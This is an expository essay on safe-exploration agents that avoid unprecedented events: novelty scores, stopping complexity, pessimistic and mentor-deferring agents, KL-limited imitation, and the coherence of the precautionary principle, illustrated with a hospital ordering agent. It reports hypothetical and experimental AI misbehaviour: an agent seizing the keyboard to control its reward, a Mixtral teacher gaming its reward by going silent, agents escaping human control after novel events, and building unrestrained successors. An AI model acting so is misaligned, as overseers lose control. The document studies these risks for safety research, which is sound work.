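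A score that detects novelty correctly can still fail to guide the agent. In Nikulin and colleagues' first attempts, the score picked out unfamiliar actions, but the agent couldn't work out how to lower it and sometimes drifted further from the recorded actions during training. They solved this by changing how the fixed network combined the situation with the action. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) identified another weakness, which they call "bonus inconsistency", and replaced the single random network with a distribution of random networks. Their corrected score works both as a bonus and as a penalty.

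An agent that judges novelty by how much a group of models disagree can perform poorly if it has too few models or too strict a limit on disagreement. When Ni and colleagues cut the number of models from 100 to five, their agent's average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 65.9. The agent plans by simulating long runs of events, and it ends a run when the models disagree too much. The best limit was the highest disagreement found anywhere in the recorded data. With a stricter limit, which the most unfamiliar tenth of the data would have exceeded, the average fell to 22.5. The shorter runs made the agent more overconfident because it had to rely more on its own guesses about later rewards, which were far too high.

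Novelty scores can even favour what is familiar. Developers who train language models on people's preferences sometimes add a bonus for answers that an earlier version of the model, known as the reference model, would rarely give. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses of this kind can push the model towards answers the reference model already favours. This happens because a separate term, which keeps the new model close to the reference model, distorts the bonus.

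A score can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with the task. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), researchers added a random-network bonus to the reward of language models learning mathematics. Accuracy fell, presumably because an answer can be unusual without being right. However, a second model that learned from the first one's attempts did better than a model trained with no bonus, so some of the unusual answers were useful.

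### Stopping complexity

All these scores require somebody to choose a level of detail. A theoretical measure called stopping complexity avoids this choice by including every possible description and penalizing each one according to its length.

*Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced the idea, and *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with directions for a driver. A direction like "Take exit 4,817" gets longer as the exit number grows, but "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit on reaching it.

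Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use this as a measure of novelty, and their agent hands control to a mentor at sufficiently novel moments. A computer program reads the agent's history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and at some point it may halt. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly there:

K_stop(x) = the smallest length of any program p that halts after reading exactly x

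Here x is the history up to that moment, and length is in bits. A low K_stop means high novelty, since a short rule is enough to separate this moment from everything before it. A related quantity, the stopping probability, adds up all the programs that halt there and gives short ones more weight:

M_stop(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that halts after reading exactly x

This is the probability that a program written by flipping coins would halt at that moment.

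Suppose the pharmacy has a red button that nobody has ever pressed, and then the agent presses it. A short program can find that moment by checking after each step whether somebody has just pressed the button, and halting the first time somebody has. If this program is 20 bits long, the moment's stopping probability is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, whether the first press comes after a day or after ten years.

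A program for the thousandth press must also contain the number 1,000. By Ebtekar and Cohen's formula, this adds about 17 bits, give or take a constant, so the guaranteed score is about 100,000 times lower. The actual score could still be high if that press were unusual in some other way, such as being the first during a power cut.

This largely solves the problem of the insulin order. A program that identifies the order by the exact stock of 500 medicines must list all 500 stock levels, so it is very long and adds almost nothing to the score. A program that identifies it as "the first insulin order more than twice the usual size" is much shorter and adds much more.

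There is also a limit on how many moments can be novel. Take a single history and run a coin-flip program on it. The program may halt after the tenth step or after the thousandth, but it can't do both. The stopping probabilities of the different moments are therefore chances of mutually exclusive outcomes, so they can't add up to more than 1. In fact they add up to less, because some programs never halt. If k moments each have a stopping probability of at least θ, then:

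k × θ < 1, so k < 1/θ

If θ is one in 100, fewer than 100 moments can reach the threshold, even in an endless history. Vovk and Pavlovic had found almost the same limit for a closely related measure, on which at most 2ᵏ − 1 moments in one history can score above 2⁻ᵏ.

In practice, the limit may be very loose. θ has to be as low as 2⁻²⁰ to guarantee catching the first press of the red button, and that allows about a million novel moments. At 26,000 decisions a year, the medicine agent could treat every decision as novel for 40 years without exceeding the limit. A program that could recognise a red button in camera footage would be far longer than 20 bits, and every extra bit doubles the limit.

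The measure also has some odd results. A program that halts at step 1,048,576 can be very short, because that number is 2²⁰, so that step counts as fairly novel even if nothing happens then. The first day on which no ward runs short of anything may be as novel as the first serious shortage.

No computer can calculate stopping complexity in general, because no method can always tell whether a program will eventually halt. An agent could run more and more programs and add up the ones that had halted at the present moment. Its estimate could only rise, so it might establish that a moment was novel but could never be sure that it wasn't.

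### Features and reference computers

The practical scores still depend on the features that the designer gives the agent. If the records leave out the supplier's name, the first order from an unknown supplier will look like any other. The agent may also flag an order as new just because its label has changed, if the records include the colour of the packaging.

Stopping complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. A computer with a built-in instruction for "insulin order" needs fewer bits to describe one than a computer that has to build the concept from scratch. Mathematicians usually regard this as a minor problem. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the standard result that changing the reference computer changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits,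 whatever the string. Andreev and colleagues also define stopping complexity only up to a fixed number of bits.

A fixed difference in program length between reference computers hardly matters when the programs are millions of bits long. But novel moments are the ones that short programs can find, and for short programs a difference of 20 bits can change the stopping probability by a factor of a million. The order for 900 vials could be among the most novel moments in the pharmacy's history with one reference computer and fall well below the threshold with another.

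## Agents built to avoid the unprecedented

An agent can detect that something is new and still not avoid it. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed infers that Alice's instructions contain no information about lava. Suppose it therefore treats crossing a lava tile as equally likely to be worth −50, 0 or +50 to her. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will drive across lava as if it were bare ground to save a few steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on Cohen and Hutter's agent. The robot will avoid the lava because of its uncertainty only if it is also averse to risk.

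Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst. It samples reward functions that Alice might have meant, scores each route by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, and takes the route with the highest score. The lava route now scores −50 and a detour scores −4, so the robot takes the detour. In their tests, the robot did much better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. They suspected this was because a limited sample may not contain any single reward function that penalises every kind of bad tile.

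Planning for the worst also needs a point of comparison, because rewards only measure how good one option is relative to another. Say the medicine agent, unsure what the hospital values, is choosing between the usual ordering plan and the untried one. If it scores both relative to the usual plan, that plan always gets 0, and the new one wins only if it is better under every reward function the agent considers. Scoring them relative to the new plan puts that requirement on the usual plan instead. The point of comparison therefore acts like the burden of proof in strong precaution, and a designer could set it without noticing. The team tried three for the robot: staying where it started, its typical behaviour in training, and an average over all possible routes. Typical training behaviour worked best, probably because the new maps were mostly like the old ones.

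Later work separates representing uncertainty from deciding how to act on it. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot first infers what its designer might have wanted, then prefers actions whose reward varies little across those possibilities. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider a more general case in which some of an idealised agent's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point. The agent can treat the missing probability as a chance that it will die, or as total ignorance, which leaves it with a set of probability distributions. If it treats it as ignorance, the designer still has to choose a rule for acting on that set, such as picking the action with the best worst case.

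### Assuming the worst of the likeliest worlds

Cohen and Hutter apply worst-case planning to all of an agent's uncertainty about its world. Their agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. It assigns each model a probability of being true and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose a policy, it selects models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models.

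An example with invented numbers shows how β affects the medicine agent. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent has four models of what the new ordering plan would do.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the new plan | Value of the usual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new plan works well | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| It works, with some delays | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Suppliers can't keep up with it | 8% | 0.1 | 0.65 |
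| It leads to a collapse in supply | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that averaged over all four models would value the new plan at about 0.79 and the usual plan at about 0.69, so it would switch. With β at 85 per cent, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models. The new plan's worst case is 0.8, so the agent still switches. With β at 95 per cent, it also considers the third model. The new plan's worst case drops to 0.1, so the agent keeps the usual plan.

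A pessimistic agent can't consider every model, since some model will nearly always predict disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which this extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

An agent this cautious would never find out whether the new plan works, so it sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, such as the hospital's pharmacist. At each step it picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world. It defers if

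X > Y + Z

where X is the mentor's value, Y is the value of the agent's own best policy in the worst case, and Z is a random positive number. Suppose β is 95 per cent, so Y is 0.65. The agent happens to pick the first world-model, along with a model in which the pharmacist would adopt the new plan, so X is 0.9. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 12.5 per cent. The pharmacist may then try the new plan. If it goes well, the gloomier models lose weight and the agent can start using the plan itself.

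The agent also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case reward of zero (Y = 0). Its designers promise to keep real rewards above zero, so this happens only a limited number of times.

Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They don't say how long either takes. In a world with traps, one early mistake can ruin everything afterwards, so nobody can put a general limit on how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy.

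### The proof that it respects precedent

The main safety result is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. It applies to a given event that has not yet happened, such as somebody pressing the pharmacy's red button. According to the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause the event, because either the mentor will cause it first or it will never happen.

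The proof relies on a fictional world. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a copy that makes exactly the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Before anyone presses the button, nothing the agent sees can distinguish the two models. Whatever happens, the weight of μ_E stays at the same fraction of the weight of μ. This fraction is called c_E:

c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ)

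where w is the weight at the start.

The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so if μ_E has a weight greater than 1 − β, the agent must consider it. Pressing the button then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does not press it. If another policy has a worst case above 0, the agent prefers that policy, and if none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

The remaining danger is that misleading evidence might push down the weight of the true model, and that of μ_E with it. A standard result in probability limits this risk. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The agent is safe as long as that weight stays above (1 − β)/c_E, so:

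P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ))

The product c_E × w(μ) is the starting weight of μ_E, and it may be tiny. If the true model's starting weight and c_E are both one in 1,000, the product is one in a million. For an agent with a β of 95 per cent, the right-hand side is then far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee safety with 99 per cent probability, β would have to be 99.999999 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period would help. If this raised the true model's weight to one half, a β of 99.9995 per cent would be enough.

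The designers don't have to describe the event E, or even think of it. They only need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise E, since the agent's list of models must include one that can detect when E has happened. This is the theorem's main attraction, because nobody can list every possible catastrophe in advance.

The proof also shows that no evidence short of a precedent can make the agent less wary of E. A careful simulation of the button might convince a pharmacist that it was harmless, but μ and μ_E predict the same simulation results, so a simulation that raises the weight of the true model, μ, raises the weight of μ_E by the same factor. The agent has no explicit penalty for novelty, and its caution comes from uncertainty about the world. But when an event is simple enough for μ_E to be on the list, the agent behaves as if novelty were a hazard until the event has a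 precedent.

In an online post about Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen gives a more intuitive argument that may require the agent to be much less pessimistic. An agent could have two theories of what determines its reward. The first is that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain computer. An ordinary agent that believed the second theory might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considered both would expect little reward from doing so, because under the first theory it would upset the operators.

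### Gradual harm and shared responsibility

Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. If the agent cancels a contract and the last box of an antibiotic runs out six months later, μ_E lowers the value of cancelling but doesn't reduce it to zero, because the agent would still collect six months of reward. The theorem can also apply to "an action that will eventually cause E", since that is also an event, but recognising it may take too much computation.

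Under the theorem, the agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, in a world where heads earns 1 and tails earns one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer watching for a bias will eventually become 99 per cent certain that there is one, which would probably never have happened with the mentor alone.

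That moment of certainty is itself an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that triggers it. The mentor therefore probably will, by choosing heads and crossing the threshold after the agent has brought the record close to it. This is harmless with a coin, but a pharmacist could similarly place a routine order that empties a budget the agent had nearly used up.

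### A huge penalty that never comes

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a 2026 design whose creators measure novelty by stopping complexity, gets its caution differently, from a false belief about which rewards are possible. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain, by its own estimate, from trying something strange. The agent maximises expected reward rather than planning for the worst case, so its caution comes entirely from the false belief.

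A mentor takes over whenever the agent expects a value of −1 or less. As with the earlier agent, "value" here means a weighted average of future rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Let q be the probability that every reward from now on will be −L. If this doesn't happen, the value is at most 1, so:

V ≤ 1 × (1 − q) + (−L) × q = 1 − (L + 1)q

The right-hand side reaches −1 when (L + 1)q = 2, which gives:

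q = 2/(L + 1)

If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor, however good the agent's other prospects are. If L is 99, it takes a 2 per cent chance.

New events create such chances because the agent starts with every computable world-model, including "everything is normal until the first press of the red button, and then every reward is −L". Each press that goes well rules out some of these models, but before the first press none of them has had a chance to fail. A model's weight halves with every extra bit in its program, so short descriptions of disaster carry the most weight. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. The designers proved that the agent will never cause E before a mentor does if

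L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a fixed number that depends on the computer running the programs.

Each extra bit needed to recognise an event doubles the L required. Even if C were 0, covering every event that takes up to 20 bits to recognise would require an L of about a million, and covering those that take up to 40 bits would require about a trillion. A catastrophe that people fear, such as a shortage that harms patients across a country, would take far more than 20 bits to recognise from raw data.

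A larger L has costs too. The agent may need many precedents before it can do something itself. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, the designers' formula implies that mentors must cause E about 36 times before the agent can. The limit on the expected number of safety handovers also rises in proportion to L:

expected handovers ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

If L is 999, the weighting factor γ for later rewards is 0.99, and the true world-model is only 100 bits long (a very generous assumption), the formula allows nearly seven million handovers. At 26,000 decisions a year, that is more than 260 years of constant supervision. The actual number could be much lower, but nobody has shown that it would be.

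The agent also hands over at random so that it can learn from its mentors, with a probability of 1/∛t at step t. This is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000, and each handover lasts for a number of steps. The designers measure performance by regret, which here means how far the agent falls short of its best mentor, squared and added up over time. Over T steps, the expected regret is at most of the order of:

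T^(2/3) × log T

Average regret per step therefore shrinks slowly towards zero. Going from a million steps to a billion reduces this limit by a factor of less than seven. The full formula also has terms that grow with the square and cube of L, so doubling L to cover one more bit can weaken the performance guarantee by a factor of four or more. The guarantee is possible despite traps because it compares the agent with what a mentor could do from the agent's current position, even if the agent has already made that position worse.

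### Staying close to an imitator of humans

Another way to discourage strange behaviour is to keep an agent close to a model that imitates people. Developers often do this with language models. They first train a model to predict human writing and then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

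KL = the average of log(agent's probability/imitator's probability), over the things the agent does

If the agent always does something that the imitator would do one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10. It is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show why keeping an agent close to an imitator of human behaviour can fail. The imitator only approximates the people it learned from. Suppose a pharmacist would never order without checking the patient records, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to skipping the check. An agent that skips the check 0.5 per cent of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the pharmacist.

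The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal imitator considers every computable theory of how people behave. For each theory that fits the records, another agrees with it until some unprecedented event E and then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The records can't rule this theory out because E hasn't happened. μ_E is constructed in the same way, but it makes the pessimistic agent hold back, because that agent can't rule out that E leads to disaster. Here, the imitator gives the agent room to behave outrageously after E, since people might do the same.

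If the second theory needs Δ more bits than the first, the imitator must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. The agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after E for a total divergence of at most about Δ bits. This limit is low if E and the reward are simple to describe. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting after E, so a penalty that looks strict when averaged per action may be weak overall.

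More data about people barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So however long the records are, something simple and new will probably still happen.

The researchers also tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. It played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. The researchers limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. In both settings it learned to stay silent much of the time, because the student then tended to stay silent too, which the scoring program rated as neutral. The model used most of its allowed divergence on the first few silences, and later silences added very little.

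An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 88.7 per cent of the time to those of the model with the larger allowance. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who kept ignoring a student, so the agent probably behaved less like real teachers than like the model that imitated them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. But it didn't involve an unprecedented event, and Mixtral was too weak to test the more alarming prediction that an agent would use such an event to escape human control.

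### A pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes an agent that imitates a person but underestimates how likely that person is to take each action. The agent keeps a set of the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks the person for help.

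Suppose two models of the pharmacist remain. One gives a normal order a probability of 70 per cent, a double order 30 per cent and no order zero. The other gives them 60, 10 and 30 per cent. The imitator places a normal order 60 per cent of the time and a double order 10 per cent of the time, and never skips the order. It asks the pharmacist the other 30 per cent of the time.

If the true model of the pharmacist is in the set, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the pharmacist would. So any agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the pharmacist. It can't do anything the pharmacist would never do, even after an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

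The true model stays in the set with high probability if the designer sets the entry threshold low enough. But a lower threshold lets in more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. The imitator's probability of asking provably declines over time. In a simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

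The theory gives much weaker assurance that such an imitator would rarely ask. The proof limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, and with the simulation's settings that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely. The simulated imitator asked far less often than this limit allows because only about half a million models were possible and one of them was exactly right, but no such list of models exists for a real pharmacist.

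### What the proofs depend on

Nobody can run these agents in full. The Golden Handcuffs agent isn't computable because it averages over every computable world-model, including ones that never finish a prediction. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by limiting the computation each model can use, but their agent would still be far too slow for any complex task. In a post about that design, Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst case with an opponent that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. The opponent might miss the model that matters, and the proof would no longer apply. Cohen and colleagues similarly worry that if a handful of trained networks replaced the pessimistic imitator's set, the networks might all overlook the same possibility.

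The proofs also assume that the models the agent starts with include the true one. This assumption is mild for an agent that considers every computable world, but strong for any practical substitute.

Even a perfect version might not be very useful. Cohen doubts whether an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would still do much better than its mentor. The guarantees apply to harmless new events as well as harmful ones, so these agents also lose good options. The guarantees also protect only against what the mentors never do. If a pharmacist makes a dangerous mistake, the agent may later repeat it. A pharmacist who would never cause a shortage when working alone might still cause one after taking over from an agent that had run down the stock.

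The Golden Handcuffs paper also warns that the agent might build another agent without the same restraints. A mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the new one. A large enough L would prevent the agent from building its first successor, but only if a short program could recognise that event. Building a successor might look much like installing a software update, which the hospital's staff do every month.

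## Is the rule consistent with rational choice?

A proof that an agent avoids unprecedented events doesn't show that its way of choosing is rational. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued, with proofs, that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for making decisions. He showed that several versions of it conflict with other principles of choice that seem reasonable, so nobody can consistently accept them all. He did not show that the principle requires and forbids the same action, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) points out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that "inconsistent with other conditions" would be a more accurate description. Defenders of the principle can therefore reply by giving up one of those conditions, and most of the debate is about what they would lose by doing so.

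### Plans that carry the same risk

Peterson's simplest rule compares actions by their probability of leading to a "fatal" outcome, meaning one bad enough to count as a disaster. The agent should prefer the action with the lower probability and regard two actions as equally good if their probabilities are equal.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved that this rule conflicts with a principle called covariance. Under covariance, if an action gives a worse result in likely circumstances and a better result in less likely ones, swapping the two results makes the action better. Peterson's own proof needed further assumptions, including that the agent can rank all its options, whereas Stewart assumes only that an agent facing any set of options finds at least one acceptable.

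The hospital's medicine agent could meet the conflict when choosing between two ordering plans:

| Demand next month | Chance | Plan X | Plan X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | Fair result | Good result |
| Low | 30% | Good result | Fair result |
| Epidemic | 20% | Disaster | Disaster |

Plans X and X′ both have a 20 per cent chance of disaster, so under Peterson's rule the agent can't rule out either. But X′ is the same as X except that it gives the good result 50 per cent of the time instead of 30. Under covariance, only X′ is acceptable, so the agent can't follow both principles.

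The conflict comes entirely from the clause about equal risks. A defender of precaution could replace that clause with a tie-break, so that the agent chooses the plan with the lowest chance of disaster and, if the chances are equal, the one with the better results otherwise. The agent then chooses X′, as covariance requires. This repair works in general because any swap that covariance recommends either lowers the chance of disaster, so the rule recommends it too, or leaves that chance unchanged, so the tie-break recommends it. Stewart accepts in a footnote that defenders of precaution may not want the clause about equal risks, so this theorem refutes only a crude version of their view.

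However, with this tie-break, the agent considers the other results only when the risks are exactly equal. If plan X had a 19.99 per cent chance of disaster, the agent would have to choose it, no matter how much better X′ was in every other way.

### How much benefit can justify a greater risk

Peterson's second theorem concerns a milder rule, which ignores tiny risks and small differences between risks. He proved that an agent can't satisfy all four of these conditions:

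- **Minimal precaution.** If one action is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the agent prefers the safer one, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely fair one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
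- **Total order.** The agent can compare any two actions, and its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Dominance.** If one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the agent doesn't prefer the other.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble with four equally likely results: +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average result by 0.5, and moving 10 points from −10 to −5 raises it by the same amount. Under the condition, such trade-offs also apply to disasters.

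Boyer-Kassem made three objections to the theorem. One is that its framework requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can write one. For example, no such list would have included the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows. It requires only that the outcomes could be ranked by likelihood and desirability, perhaps with more information. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihood but not for desirability. Stewart's version allows some events to go unranked by likelihood and the list of outcomes to be vague and open to revision. Stewart doubts that precaution could usefully guide anyone who had no list at all.

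Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. Peterson describes the idea behind precaution as that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. The Archimedean condition rules this out, so it necessarily conflicts with precaution, as Peterson conceded. Boyer-Kassem concluded that someone who accepts precaution is merely "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". He also doubts that every outcome can be compared with every other, such as money gained in one place with lives lost in another.

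Peterson suggested extending the theorem with a rule that if two outcomes can't be compared and choosing one is permissible, so is choosing the other. Stewart gives an example in which this rule fails. Suppose a hospital is choosing among plans X, Y and Z, which rank in that order on cost and in the reverse order on safety, and it can't decide how to weigh cost against safety. It might reasonably choose X or Z, since each is best on one measure, but not Y, which is best on neither. Peterson's rule would permit Y as well.

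Stewart proves the conflict from a much weaker condition than Peterson's. It requires only that, in at least one pair of actions with the same possible outcomes, the action sufficiently more likely to end in disaster is still acceptable. It doesn't require that the benefit exactly offset the risk, or even that the two actions be comparable. A defender of precaution who rejects this condition would have to refuse every such increase in risk, whatever the benefit. Some may accept that, but most do not want to be absolutists.

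Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that minimal precaution compares actions only by their single most likely fatal outcome. In an example with invented numbers, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can try either of two repairs. The first would kill the team in one situation, which has a 10 per cent chance. The second would kill them in any of eight situations, each with a chance of about 3 per cent, or 24 per cent in all. A team following the rule would compare 10 per cent with 3 per cent and choose the second repair, even though it is more dangerous. If they described the eight situations as one, they would choose the first.

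Peterson replied, correctly, that some traditional decision rules also depend on how people describe the problem, but that doesn't make the dependence harmless. Stewart's better answer is to apply the rule only to actions with exactly one catastrophic outcome. Any more complete precautionary rule should agree with this one in such simple cases, and those cases are enough for the proof.

### Small steps and separate approvals

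The philosopher Daniel Steel objected to the word "exactly" in the Archimedean condition. Someone who can sort outcomes only into rough classes, such as "good" and "catastrophic", cannot say what would exactly offset a greater risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) therefore requires only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase in the chance of disaster. Most people seem to accept trades of this kind. In Stefánsson's example, they support research on artificial intelligence for benefits such as fewer road deaths and better diagnosis, even though scholars have warned that it could end in catastrophe.

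This weaker condition and minimal precaution together violate transitivity. Suppose the rule applies only when the chance of an insulin shortage rises by at least 5 percentage points. The hospital is considering six versions of its ordering plan, with risks of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 per cent. Each version saves enough money over the one before to justify the extra point of risk, so the hospital prefers it. By transitivity, the hospital should prefer the last version to the first. But the last version is 5 points riskier, so the rule requires the hospital to prefer the first. Its preferences are therefore circular, and a supplier could charge it a small fee for each switch and lead it back to the version it started with.

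A fixed limit on risk avoids the circle. Under this rule, the agent rejects actions whose chance of disaster is above the limit if an alternative is below it. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and two farm chemicals each have an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A regulator could approve both separately if their benefits justified the risk, but would have to reject them as a pair, because the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 5.9 per cent. Stefánsson proves that this can happen even when the chemicals don't interact. To avoid this conflict, the regulator would have to judge together every chemical that anyone might ever propose.

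Stefánsson accepts that this may not be strictly inconsistent. It may not even be a mistake, because small risks add up and limiting the total is sensible. The medicine agent could keep a running total of the risks it had taken. But the first plans to come up would then use up the allowed risk, even if better ones came later.

Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, used judgment aggregation theory to challenge the scope of Stefánsson's results. This theory studies how a group should combine its members' opinions on connected questions. Groups face a similar difficulty, because majority votes on separate questions can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent.

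### From "fatal" to "unprecedented"

These proofs do not require the outcomes to be fatal. Peterson noted that "fatal" has no formal meaning and only marks a cut-off. A designer could therefore replace it with "unprecedented", so that the agent rejects whichever action is more likely to cause an unprecedented event. If the epidemic in the table led to an unprecedented event under both plans instead of a disaster, the rule would still conflict with covariance.

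Applying the rule to unprecedented outcomes instead of fatal ones also creates a new problem, because an unprecedented outcome may be better than anything on record, while a fatal outcome is always worse than a non-fatal one. Suppose one plan has a 50 per cent chance of an ordinary month and a 30 per cent chance of the hospital's first month without any shortages. Another plan reverses those chances but is otherwise the same. If the hospital would rather have the month without shortages, covariance favours the second plan. The novelty rule rejects that plan because it makes an unprecedented event more likely, and a tie-break doesn't help because the rule doesn't rank the plans equally.

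The agent can avoid this conflict only if it would choose the ordinary month even when it could have the month without shortages for certain. Its choices would then be consistent, because it would rank every unprecedented outcome below every familiar one. But consistency is a weak defence of the rule, since an agent that ranked every Tuesday delivery below every delivery on another day could be just as consistent.

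Boyer-Kassem's defence of precaution is also much weaker when the rule is about novelty. It is reasonable to hold that no saving can make up for a patient's death, but much harder to hold that no benefit can make up for doing something for the first time. If a defender replies that any unprecedented event could conceal a disaster, then their real concern is the disaster, and novelty is only evidence of it.

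An agent that ignores small amounts of novelty can have cyclic preferences, as can one that ignores small risks. Suppose the agent counts an insulin order as new only if it is more than 50 per cent larger than the order it is being compared with. Seven successive increases of 10 per cent take an order from 500 vials to about 970. If each increase is worth having, the agent prefers each order to the one before. But the rule makes it prefer the 500-vial order to the 970-vial one, because the larger order counts as new when the two are compared directly.

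A fixed penalty for novelty, such as the 40 subtracted from the new plan's value earlier, has none of these problems. An agent with such a penalty would satisfy covariance, transitivity and the Archimedean condition, because it would be maximising expected value with the penalty included. So the charge of incoherence applies to agents that give avoiding novelty priority over everything else. A fixed penalty may be too large or too small, but that would not make the agent incoherent.

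The part of the Golden Handcuffs agent that chooses actions also maximises expected value, using a single set of starting probabilities, and it satisfies the Archimedean condition. It still requires a large benefit to accept a small risk. If L is 999, it accepts an added 1-in-10,000 chance of permanent disaster only if the plan raises its other rewards by at least about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore avoids conflict with the theorems by breaking the precautionary rule, since a large enough benefit can justify a greater risk.

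The agent as a whole is less clearly consistent. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that it usually plans as if it would never hand over to a mentor. The medicine agent might let the insulin stock run low on Wednesday, planning to reorder on Friday, and then hand over on Thursday to a pharmacist who doesn't know the plan. Each part may be consistent by itself, but the agent's plans leave out handovers that its designers know will happen.

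### When news changes a worst-case plan

Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case instead of maximising expected value. This gives a valid ranking at any one moment, since every policy gets a single number, but a problem arises when the agent learns something and chooses again.

Suppose a national shortage is about to hit exactly one of three drugs, A, B or C. The hospital has plenty of C and can afford to build a reserve of either A or B. The agent has two world-models, and both give a one-in-three chance that the shortage hits A. The first model assigns the other two-thirds to B, and the second assigns them to C. The agent gives the first model a weight of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent, so with β at 95 per cent it has to consider both. Before the agent places the order, the government will announce whether C is affected.

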